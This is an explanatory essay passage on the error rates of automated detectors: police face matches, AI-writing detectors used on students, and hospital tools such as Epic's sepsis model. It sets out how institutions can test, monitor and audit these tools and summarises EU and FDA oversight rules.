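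An officer can compare the two photographs, but a resemblance is weak evidence because the search has already picked out the strangers who look most like the culprit. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White and colleagues found that people given lists of candidates from a passport system made errors on more than half of the searches for adults. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specially trained facial examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate.

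Suppose an officer accepts 80% of true matches and 40% of such lookalikes. The officer's agreement then only doubles the odds that the match is right. If the chance was 50% beforehand, it rises to 67%, so about one in three of the matches the officer accepts is wrong.

A witness has the same difficulty. In 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams after a face search on a blurry security video, and the victim then picked him out of a set of photos. The New York Times reported that he was eight inches taller and about 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had described, and that his phone had been about 12 miles from the scene. Prosecutors later dropped the case. The face search had produced a lookalike, so the victim's choice was not an independent check on the match, though it may have seemed to confirm it.

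### What police should require

The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that police had wrongfully arrested at least eight Americans after face matches. It also found 15 police departments that had arrested people identified this way without independent evidence linking them to the crime. In most of the eight cases, police could have cleared the suspect through basic work such as checking an alibi. Police often don't disclose that they used a face search, so nobody knows the total number of such arrests, and these cases can't give an error rate.

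New York's police already treated a match as a lead, not sufficient grounds for arrest, but the rule failed to protect Williams because the photo line-up counted as further evidence. In 2020 Detroit police had arrested another man with the same surname, Robert Williams, for stealing watches. A search had matched him to a security video, and a security contractor who had seen only the video, not the theft, had then picked out his photograph. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may not arrest anyone on the basis of a face match alone, or of a match followed directly by a photo line-up.

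New evidence is most useful if it could have come out differently for an innocent lookalike, as fingerprints, a phone's location or stolen goods could. Another opinion on the resemblance would add much less. If officers need such evidence before making an arrest, a face search can be valuable even when most of its candidates are wrong, because officers can discard them first. The drawback is that innocent people still come under investigation.

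### Why nobody can settle who wrote an essay

Detectors of machine-written text look for statistical patterns, such as unusually predictable words. But a person can write any sentence that a language model can, and a finished essay usually carries no trace of its origin. A teacher can get useful indirect evidence by asking for earlier drafts or questioning the student about the argument, but a student may have kept no drafts, or may understand an essay that a machine wrote.

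Early detectors of AI-written text were often wrong. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of them as AI-written, but hardly any essays by American schoolchildren. Non-native writers tend to use a narrower range of words, which makes their writing more predictable and so more likely to be flagged. OpenAI withdrew its own detector that year because of low accuracy.

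Some detectors have improved greatly since then. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that the best commercial detector they tested had near-zero rates of both false alarms and misses, though others did worse. People can become good at the task too. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked five people who often used language models for writing to judge 300 articles, and the majority verdict was wrong on only one. Both studies used texts of known origin, so their results may not hold for a school whose students' essays differ from those texts.

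### Should a detector play any part in discipline?

Even a small error rate can produce many false accusations. Suppose students submit 10,000 essays, 1,000 of them machine-written, and a detector flags 90% of the machine-written essays and 1% of the human-written ones. It will flag 900 machine-written essays and 90 human-written ones, so about one accused student in 11 will be innocent. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, one in 101 would be.

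The risk to each student also grows with each essay. If the errors are unrelated, someone who honestly writes 40 essays during a degree has about a 33% chance of at least one false alarm at the 1% rate, and 4% at the 0.1% rate. But if a detector reacts to a student's usual style, the same person may be accused repeatedly, and each new alarm will look like confirmation of the earlier ones.

ABC News reported in October 2025 that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 allegations of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. The university dismissed about a quarter of the allegations after investigating, and it stopped using its AI detector in March 2025. The investigations may have cleared some guilty students and found some innocent ones guilty.

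There is a reasonable case for using detectors. Ignoring machine-written work is unfair to students who write their own. Without a detector, teachers will act on their own suspicions, which may be less accurate and more biased against students who write in a second language. A detector with a very low false-alarm rate could protect some of these students from false accusations.

The main argument against using AI detectors on student writing is that a false alarm is hard to disprove. A patient with a false alarm can have another scan, and a wrongly matched suspect may have an alibi, but a wrongly accused student has to prove that no machine was involved, often with only the essay as evidence. The school rarely finds out which accusations were wrong, so it can't learn from its mistakes. If it counts the students it punished as correctly detected, its records will make the detector look more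 accurate than it is.

A penalty, like surgery, requires a much higher probability that the alarm is right than a further check does. An alarm from a well-tested detector can justify a conversation about the work if the teacher knows the error rate and treats an awkward answer cautiously. The alarm alone should not justify a penalty, even when the detector is usually right, because the student has no fair way to contest it. A school that needs to be sure who did the work can have all students, not only those the software flags, write under supervision or explain their work aloud as part of the assessment.

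## How should an institution introduce, monitor and revise its reliance?

A hospital that buys a detector usually has only the maker's figures and perhaps a test from another hospital. Either can be badly wrong for the buying hospital's patients, as hundreds of American hospitals found with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems makes record-keeping software for hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that repeatedly estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from their record. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model by the time University of Michigan researchers published a large independent test in 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The counts below follow from the paper's figures.

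| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught a third of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alarms were true. An alarm roughly doubled the odds that a patient had sepsis. In most of the cases it caught, doctors had given antibiotics in time. Only 183 alarms, about one in 38, were for a patient with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

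The AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76–0.83 that Epic had reported. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, which gives Epic's range, combined three independent studies and found an AUC of 0.65. Part of the gap comes from the reference standard. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but relied on billing codes, which define sepsis and its timing too imprecisely to be useful to doctors.

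The model's inputs also included whether doctors had already given antibiotics, which they do when they suspect an infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 patients. Over the whole hospital stay, the model scored a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. That fell to 62% with only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, hardly better than guessing, with only those from before a doctor ordered a blood culture.

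In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can train on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had each trained it this way. For each system, they found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

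| Health system | Score needed | AUC | Base rate | Share of alarms that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 4.1% | 13% |
| Oregon | 29 | 0.85 | 6.4% | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 37 | 0.90 | 3.5% | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 35 | 0.92 | 1.8% | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at every site. It also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But if Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but because sepsis was less common there than in Oregon, a smaller share of its alarms were true.

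The 60% figure also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour, because Epic advises against using scores from that hour if a blood count isn't available yet. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught only about 42% of the total.

Epic told the journalist Anuja Vaidya that the studies in the meta-analysis mostly covered its first-generation models, and that it advises customers to validate models locally. But by Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second.

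### State the decision first

Before testing a detector, a hospital should write down which decision it is meant to change, including who will receive the alarm, what they would have done without it, and what they will do in response. For sepsis, the plan might be that a nurse examines the patient within 30 minutes and a doctor then decides whether to give antibiotics. The hospital would then know to test the model on scores from before the doctor suspected anything, because even an accurate alarm can change nothing if it arrives after the blood culture.

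The hospital can use old cases to make a first estimate of the detector's benefit. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, suggests calculating an "enhanced detection rate". If radiologists' reports recorded 200 brain bleeds and the detector correctly flagged another 10 that the reports left out, the rate is 10 ÷ 200, or 5%. Someone has to confirm that the 10 were real. A second look at the scans may be enough for brain bleeds, but for signs nobody can see, the hospital would need later diagnoses.

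### Run a silent trial

In a silent trial, the hospital runs the detector on live cases without showing the results to the people treating the patients. This lets the hospital check things it can't learn from old cases, such as whether the right images reach the software and how many alarms staff would receive each day. It is also the best time to measure accuracy, because nobody has yet acted on an alarm.

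Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in Massachusetts, did this with the second version of Epic's sepsis model before deciding whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports how the model performed against three standard definitions of sepsis in 198,494 hospital visits between March and August 2024.

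| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 |

The number of cases varied by a factor of more than two depending on the definition, so a hospital should choose its reference standard before it sees the results. Otherwise, it may be tempted to pick whichever standard makes the detector look best.

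At one threshold, the model caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases and wrongly flagged 19% of the other visits. That would have meant about 250 flagged patients a day across the nine hospitals, about 29 of them with sepsis. A manager can use these figures to work out whether there are enough nurses to respond, which is hard to do from an AUC. The model was also less accurate in intensive care than in emergency departments, with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.90 for predicting sepsis within eight hours.

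A silent trial should last longer when the disease is rarer. To measure a sensitivity of around 70% to within 10 percentage points, a hospital needs about 80 patients with the disease. If 3% of patients have it, the trial must include about 2,700 patients. For pancreatic cancer, at the general adult rate, it would have to include more than 600,000. A single hospital could use a silent trial to measure the false-alarm rate of a detector like PANDA, but to measure its sensitivity, the hospital would have to pool results with others or add old scans of known cancers.

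A silent trial can't show how staff will respond to the alarms or whether patients will benefit. The hospital needs to decide beforehand what to do if the researchers notice an alarm that looks urgent and correct. Telling the doctor may be right, but the researchers should record that they did, because the case is then no longer a fair test.

### Set the threshold and begin with the safest use

The hospital can now choose a threshold based on its own base rate and how it weighs a missed case against a needless test. Dutta and colleagues set their threshold with a rule that balances sensitivity against specificity. That rule makes sense for comparing definitions, but it doesn't account for harm.

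The hospital should count alarms as staff will experience them. Epic's model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alarms. In the study by Wong and colleagues, 13–26% of flagged patients had sepsis at some point in their stay, but only 2–4% of the individual high scores came in the four hours before it began. The hospital can silence repeat alarms for, say, eight hours. That reduces their number considerably but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

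If too many alarms are false, the hospital can also limit the detector to patients who are more likely to have the disease. Brady and colleagues give the example of a collapsed-lung detector, which raises fewer false alarms for each true one when it runs only on X-rays of inpatients.

An institution should first use the tool live where a mistake does little harm and somebody is likely to notice it. For a cancer detector, that usually means using it as a safety net, with a small team looking again at any scan it flags. If that works, the alarms can go directly to the radiologists, and later the institution might use the detector's scores to decide how many people read each scan. Letting the detector clear scans alone should come last, because nobody would then check for its misses. Brady and colleagues likewise want stronger evidence and a longer record of real-world use before a system gets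 more autonomy.

Introducing the detector in stages also allows a fair comparison. If a hospital group draws lots to decide which of its hospitals starts first, those still waiting can serve as a control group. Few groups could start everywhere on the same day anyway, so they lose little by doing this.

### Fix the rules for widening and withdrawal

Before the detector raises its first alarm, the hospital should decide which results would justify using it more widely and which would require pausing or withdrawing it. By the time results arrive, the people who chose the detector will have spent money and risked their reputations on it, and they can explain away almost any figure.

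The rules have to allow for chance. Suppose a detector raises 100 alarms a month, and 8% of its alarms are normally true. A rule that pauses it after any month with fewer than five true alarms would take effect about one month in 11 even if nothing had changed. A better rule might pause the detector only after two such months in a row, or use a longer period. But a single serious failure, such as a day when the detector processed no scans, should trigger an immediate response.

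Brady and colleagues advise planning who will be told when performance drops and how the department will work during the investigation. The plan matters most when the detector has replaced a person. A hospital that uses the detector in place of a second radiologist can't simply switch it off unless another radiologist is available.

### Why performance drifts

Detectors can lose accuracy without anyone changing them when hospitals buy new scanners, adjust scanning procedures or start to see different patients. The first wave of COVID-19 had this effect on Epic's sepsis model. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes how alerts rose even though the hospitals had fewer patients, and nurses at Michigan reported "levels that felt untenable". Some of those alerts may have correctly flagged very sick patients, but they still took up nurses'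 time.

Updates from the maker can cause the same problem. Brady and colleagues cite a commercial breast-screening detector that recalled a substantially different share of women after an update, so its users had to reset the threshold.

Two inexpensive checks detect different kinds of change. In the first, the hospital regularly runs the detector on the same set of old cases. If the results differ, the software has changed. This check can't reveal a change in scanners or patients, because the old images stay the same. In the second, the hospital tracks the share of cases that set off an alarm each week, separately for each scanner. A sudden rise on one machine after an upgrade suggests a technical fault. A rise on every machine in January may only mean that more people are ill, and the hospital would have to check outcomes to find out.

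Brady and colleagues recommend a fresh evaluation at least once a year and after any new version. They also suggest continuously comparing the tool's alarms with radiologists' reports. This check works for findings radiologists can see, but when a tool detects hidden signs, its alarms are expected to differ often from the reports, and more agreement could mean that it had stopped detecting those signs.

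### When treatment hides a correct alarm

Outcomes can mislead too, because doctors act on alarms. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* discusses a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Suppose it correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk each. Doctors treat them all, the treatment halves the risk, and 20 patients develop the problem instead of 40. The model now seems to have overstated the risk twofold, although its warnings led to treatment that prevented 20 emergencies.

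Conversely, a harmful model can look accurate. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that certain patients will die whatever doctors do, so doctors withhold intensive treatment and the patients die. Their deaths make the predictions look correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* therefore warns against treating a high AUC after introduction as good news and a low one as bad. It also shows that a model whose probabilities are equally well calibrated before and after introduction isn't useful for deciding on treatment. If acting on the model had lowered patients' risk, its predicted probabilities would now be too high.

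A sepsis alarm can even affect whether a patient is recorded as having sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, an infection counts as suspected when a doctor orders both a culture and antibiotics, so a false alarm that prompts a doctor to order them can be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, though the recorded rate of sepsis at their four sites didn't change after the new version arrived.

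*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes one solution, which is to withhold the tool's output for a few randomly chosen patients and measure its accuracy among them. This is easy to defend while nobody knows whether the tool helps. Once doctors depend on the tool, patients whose output is withheld may receive worse care. The problem is smaller for cancer detectors, because a biopsy can confirm the cancer before anyone treats it.

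### Find the cases nobody followed up

A hospital learns most about the patients it investigates, and it mainly investigates those the AI tool flags. The cases the tool misses therefore stay hidden, as in the figures from Ningbo.

A hospital can estimate how many cases a detector misses by checking a random sample of its all-clears. Suppose the detector analyses 20,000 scans in a year, and the hospital gives a reliable second test to everyone the detector flags and to a random tenth of the others.

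| | Scans | Tested | Disease found | Estimated total with disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 300 |
| All-clear | 19,000 | 1,900 | 10 | 100 |

Each of the 10 cases in the sample stands for ten patients with the disease, so the detector probably missed about 100. It flagged 300 others, so its estimated sensitivity is 300 ÷ 400, or 75%. Because the sample contained only 10 cases, anything from about 62% to 86% is plausible. Without the sample, the hospital would know only of the 300 cases the detector flagged and might think it missed nobody.

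The hospital must choose at random which all-clears to test. If doctors chose, they would pick patients who seemed ill, and multiplying the cases found by ten would greatly overstate the number missed. The hospital may still test some groups more heavily if it records the proportion tested in each. For example, it could test half of the scans that scored just below the threshold, where misses are most likely, and count each case found as two.

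The second test must be able to find what the detector missed. Having another radiologist reread the scans could catch visible signs but not hidden ones. The test must also be safe enough to offer to people who are probably healthy, which rules out a biopsy.

Sampling people who were given an all-clear hardly works for rare diseases. At the general rate of pancreatic cancer, a sample of 1,900 would usually include no cases. A hospital would do better to check a cancer registry for later diagnoses among everyone it scanned. This takes years, and some of those cancers will have started after the scan, but it covers all 19,000 people with an all-clear.

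### Audit overrides in both directions

Staff can go wrong by following the detector or by overruling it, so an audit that covers only overrides misses the cases where they were wrong to follow it.

| Detector's output | What staff did | Mistake to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Followed it | Needless test |
| Alarm | Dismissed it | Missed disease |
| All-clear | Accepted it | Missed disease |
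| All-clear | Investigated anyway | Needless test |

A hospital can check whether staff dismiss the right alarms by testing a random sample of patients whose alarms were dismissed and comparing the results with its threshold for acting. This is more useful than tracking the share of alarms dismissed, which can't show whether those dismissals were right. Suppose the hospital thinks another scan is worthwhile above a 2% chance of cancer. If 5% of the sampled patients have cancer, staff are dismissing too many alarms. If only 0.5% have it, most of the dismissals were probably sound, though the average may hide a few clear mistakes. The same test works for alarms that staff follow. If only 1% of those patients have cancer, staff are following too many.

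Auditors should judge each decision by what the person knew at the time. Reading the case before learning the outcome helps them do this. Recording a reason for each override also helps, because auditors can then distinguish a good reason to dismiss an alarm about a hidden sign, such as "recent operation near the pancreas", from a weak one, such as "looks normal". Staff may be less candid if they expect the record to appear in a lawsuit.

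Hospitals can also test readers' attention by inserting cases with known answers. Airports do this with baggage screeners, whose X-ray machines sometimes add the image of a weapon to an ordinary bag. A screening programme could insert old mammograms with visible cancers that the detector had missed. If readers found far fewer of these cancers with the detector than without it, as happened in the British experiment on missed cancers, that would show they were relying on the detector too much. Inserted false alarms would show whether readers accept the detector's marks without checking them.

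Staff should know that the hospital inserts test cases, and the hospital must make sure that none of them ends up in a real patient's record. It should insert few of them, because readers who see many cancers come to expect more. For signs that no person can see, an inserted case can only check whether readers order the next test when the plan calls for it, not whether they look carefully.

### Agreement or outcomes?

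Audits of this kind assume that it matters whether staff rely on the detector appropriately. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that researchers give too much weight to the usual measures, which are trust, reliance, acceptance, and performance on the AI's own task (abbreviated as TRAP in the paper).

One of their objections is that doctors don't simply accept or reject advice. A wrong diagnosis from an AI might lead a doctor to order a test that reveals the real problem. An experiment would record that the advice misled the doctor, even though the patient would be better off. They also point out that experiments often give the AI a role it won't have in practice. A doctor may find its advice persuasive in a study, but on the ward it may arrive after the doctor has placed the order.

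Epic's first model illustrates this. A doctor who agrees with an alarm after already ordering a blood culture has relied on the model perfectly, even though the alarm helped nobody.

Sivaraman and colleagues want studies to imitate real work and to measure whether a tool helps clinicians with their wider goals. They would keep measures of reliance where those fit, and they don't propose a single replacement for them. For a hospital, the most important of those wider goals is patients' health, but judging a detector only by patients' outcomes would go further than they propose.

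Outcomes are hard to monitor because they arrive slowly and in small numbers. MASAI recruited nearly 106,000 women from 2021, reported its final results in 2026, and still couldn't establish whether AI reduced interval cancers. A single hospital that waited for cancer deaths to change would learn of a mistake too late to correct it, and by then the maker would have replaced the software several times.

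Large trials are the right way to find out whether a kind of detector helps patients, and a hospital should be reluctant to adopt one widely without such evidence. Day to day, it can track results that come sooner and matter in themselves, such as how quickly patients with sepsis receive antibiotics, how many cancers doctors find at a curable stage, and how many healthy people have a biopsy. If one of these gets worse, measures of reliance can help explain why. Those measures shouldn't be targets, because staff could meet a target for agreement with the detector just by accepting whatever it reports.

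### The EU's rules on human oversight

The current text of the AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, stop the systems, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Under the Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use such systems must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

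None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, amended the Act. According to the law firm CMS, the requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The Commission must also adopt further legal acts on the second group, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), so some details may change. Until then, detectors sold for medical use in the EU still have to meet existing EU medical device rules.

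Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that the awareness rule will achieve much. It is aimed at developers, while much automation bias comes from a tool's design and the conditions of its use. They also expect it to be hard to enforce. The experiments support some of this scepticism. Physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned worse when a language model's suggestions contained errors, and a warning wouldn't give a radiologist with 25 seconds per mammogram any more time. The rule also doesn't mention the opposite mistake, so a hospital could comply fully while its doctors dismissed most of the correct alarms about signs they couldn't see.

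Article 14 is stricter about identifying people by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border control. Two people comparing the same two photographs may both mistake a lookalike for the right person, so the rule does not replace independent evidence.

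The EU AI Act leaves the hospital to choose thresholds, decide how many alarms one person can handle, and check whether oversight works. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* proposes monitoring false alarms, misses, late diagnoses and how often physicians override the system, with contracts stating whether the developer or the hospital does each part.

### The FDA's guidance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions, but not software that analyses medical images, so a developer normally needs FDA authorisation to sell a cancer detector for scans. Exempt software must also let doctors review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. A tool that detects signs nobody can see would have difficulty meeting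 that condition, even if it used only written records.

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance on decision support, software that raises alarms about life-threatening conditions such as sepsis counted as a medical device. A January 2026 revision is more lenient towards some software that gives a single recommendation.

A law passed in December 2022 lets developers submit a plan to the FDA that describes future updates to a device and how they will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, developers can make those updates without a new application. The agency finalised its guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024. Its draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that developers explain how well a device works for different groups of patients and how they will monitor it after release.

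These documents are written for developers and contain no instructions for hospitals to run a silent trial or check a sample of the detector's all-clears. Authorisation shows that a detector met the agency's standard on the evidence the developer supplied, but Brady and colleagues stress that it doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on local patients. A hospital should also ask whether a new version falls under an authorised plan, and test that version before relying on it.

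### Professional standards in radiology

The most detailed advice for hospitals comes from the radiology profession. The joint statement by Brady and colleagues sets out five steps for local testing. The hospital measures the detector's accuracy on local data, calculates the enhanced detection rate, collects cases in which the detector would have made an important difference, sorts the detector's mistakes by type, and then decides whether to use it. Radiologists should see examples of these mistakes before they start using the detector, so that they know what to expect. The statement also calls for yearly re-evaluation, training for new staff, and a local group to oversee all AI tools.

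This advice is not legally binding, and practice has lagged behind it. In a survey that Brady and colleagues cite, a large majority of radiologists did not regularly check the accuracy of their AI tools. The American College of Radiology has since begun to recognise departments that have an oversight group, test tools before use and monitor them afterwards, but participation is voluntary.

The statement sets no minimum accuracy or sample sizes, which is reasonable because these depend on the disease and the use. It also assumes that radiologists will usually notice when the detector is wrong about a patient. That was a fair assumption for the tools then on the market, which mostly looked for things radiologists could see. Radiologists often couldn't tell when a detector like REDMOD was wrong, so the hospital would have to rely much more on follow-up tests, registries and random samples.
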